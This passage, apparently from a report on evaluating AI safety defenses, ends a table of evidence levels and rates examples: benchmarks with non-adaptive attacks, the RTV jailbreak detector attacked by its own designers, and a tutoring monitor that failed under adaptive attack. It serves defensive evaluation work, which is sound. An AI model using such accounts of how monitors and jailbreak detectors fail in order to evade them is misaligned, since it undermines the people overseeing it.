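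| 3 | Attacked by its own developers, using full knowledge of it | How each attack uses that knowledge, how the unadapted version did, what more computing achieved, and the code or settings | The developers could not break the defense in the ways they tried |
| 4 | Withstood informed outside attackers for a stated budget | The attackers' skills, access, hours and pay, every success they had, and who could withhold or edit the results | Skilled people who had studied the defense could not exceed the stated success rate within the budget |

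The MLCommons benchmark and the AI Security Leaderboard are at level 1 because their attacks can't adapt, even though outside organizations ran them. The test of RTV, the replacement for the jailbreak detector JBShield, reached level 3 because RTV's designers attacked it with full knowledge of the defense and published the failures. The best example near level 4 comes from image research, where outsiders with full knowledge of adversarial training confirmed the accuracy its developers had reported.

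The tutoring monitor did well at level 1 but failed at level 2. If the developer rewrites the monitor's prompt, these results apply only to the old version, and the new one has to be tested again from level 1.
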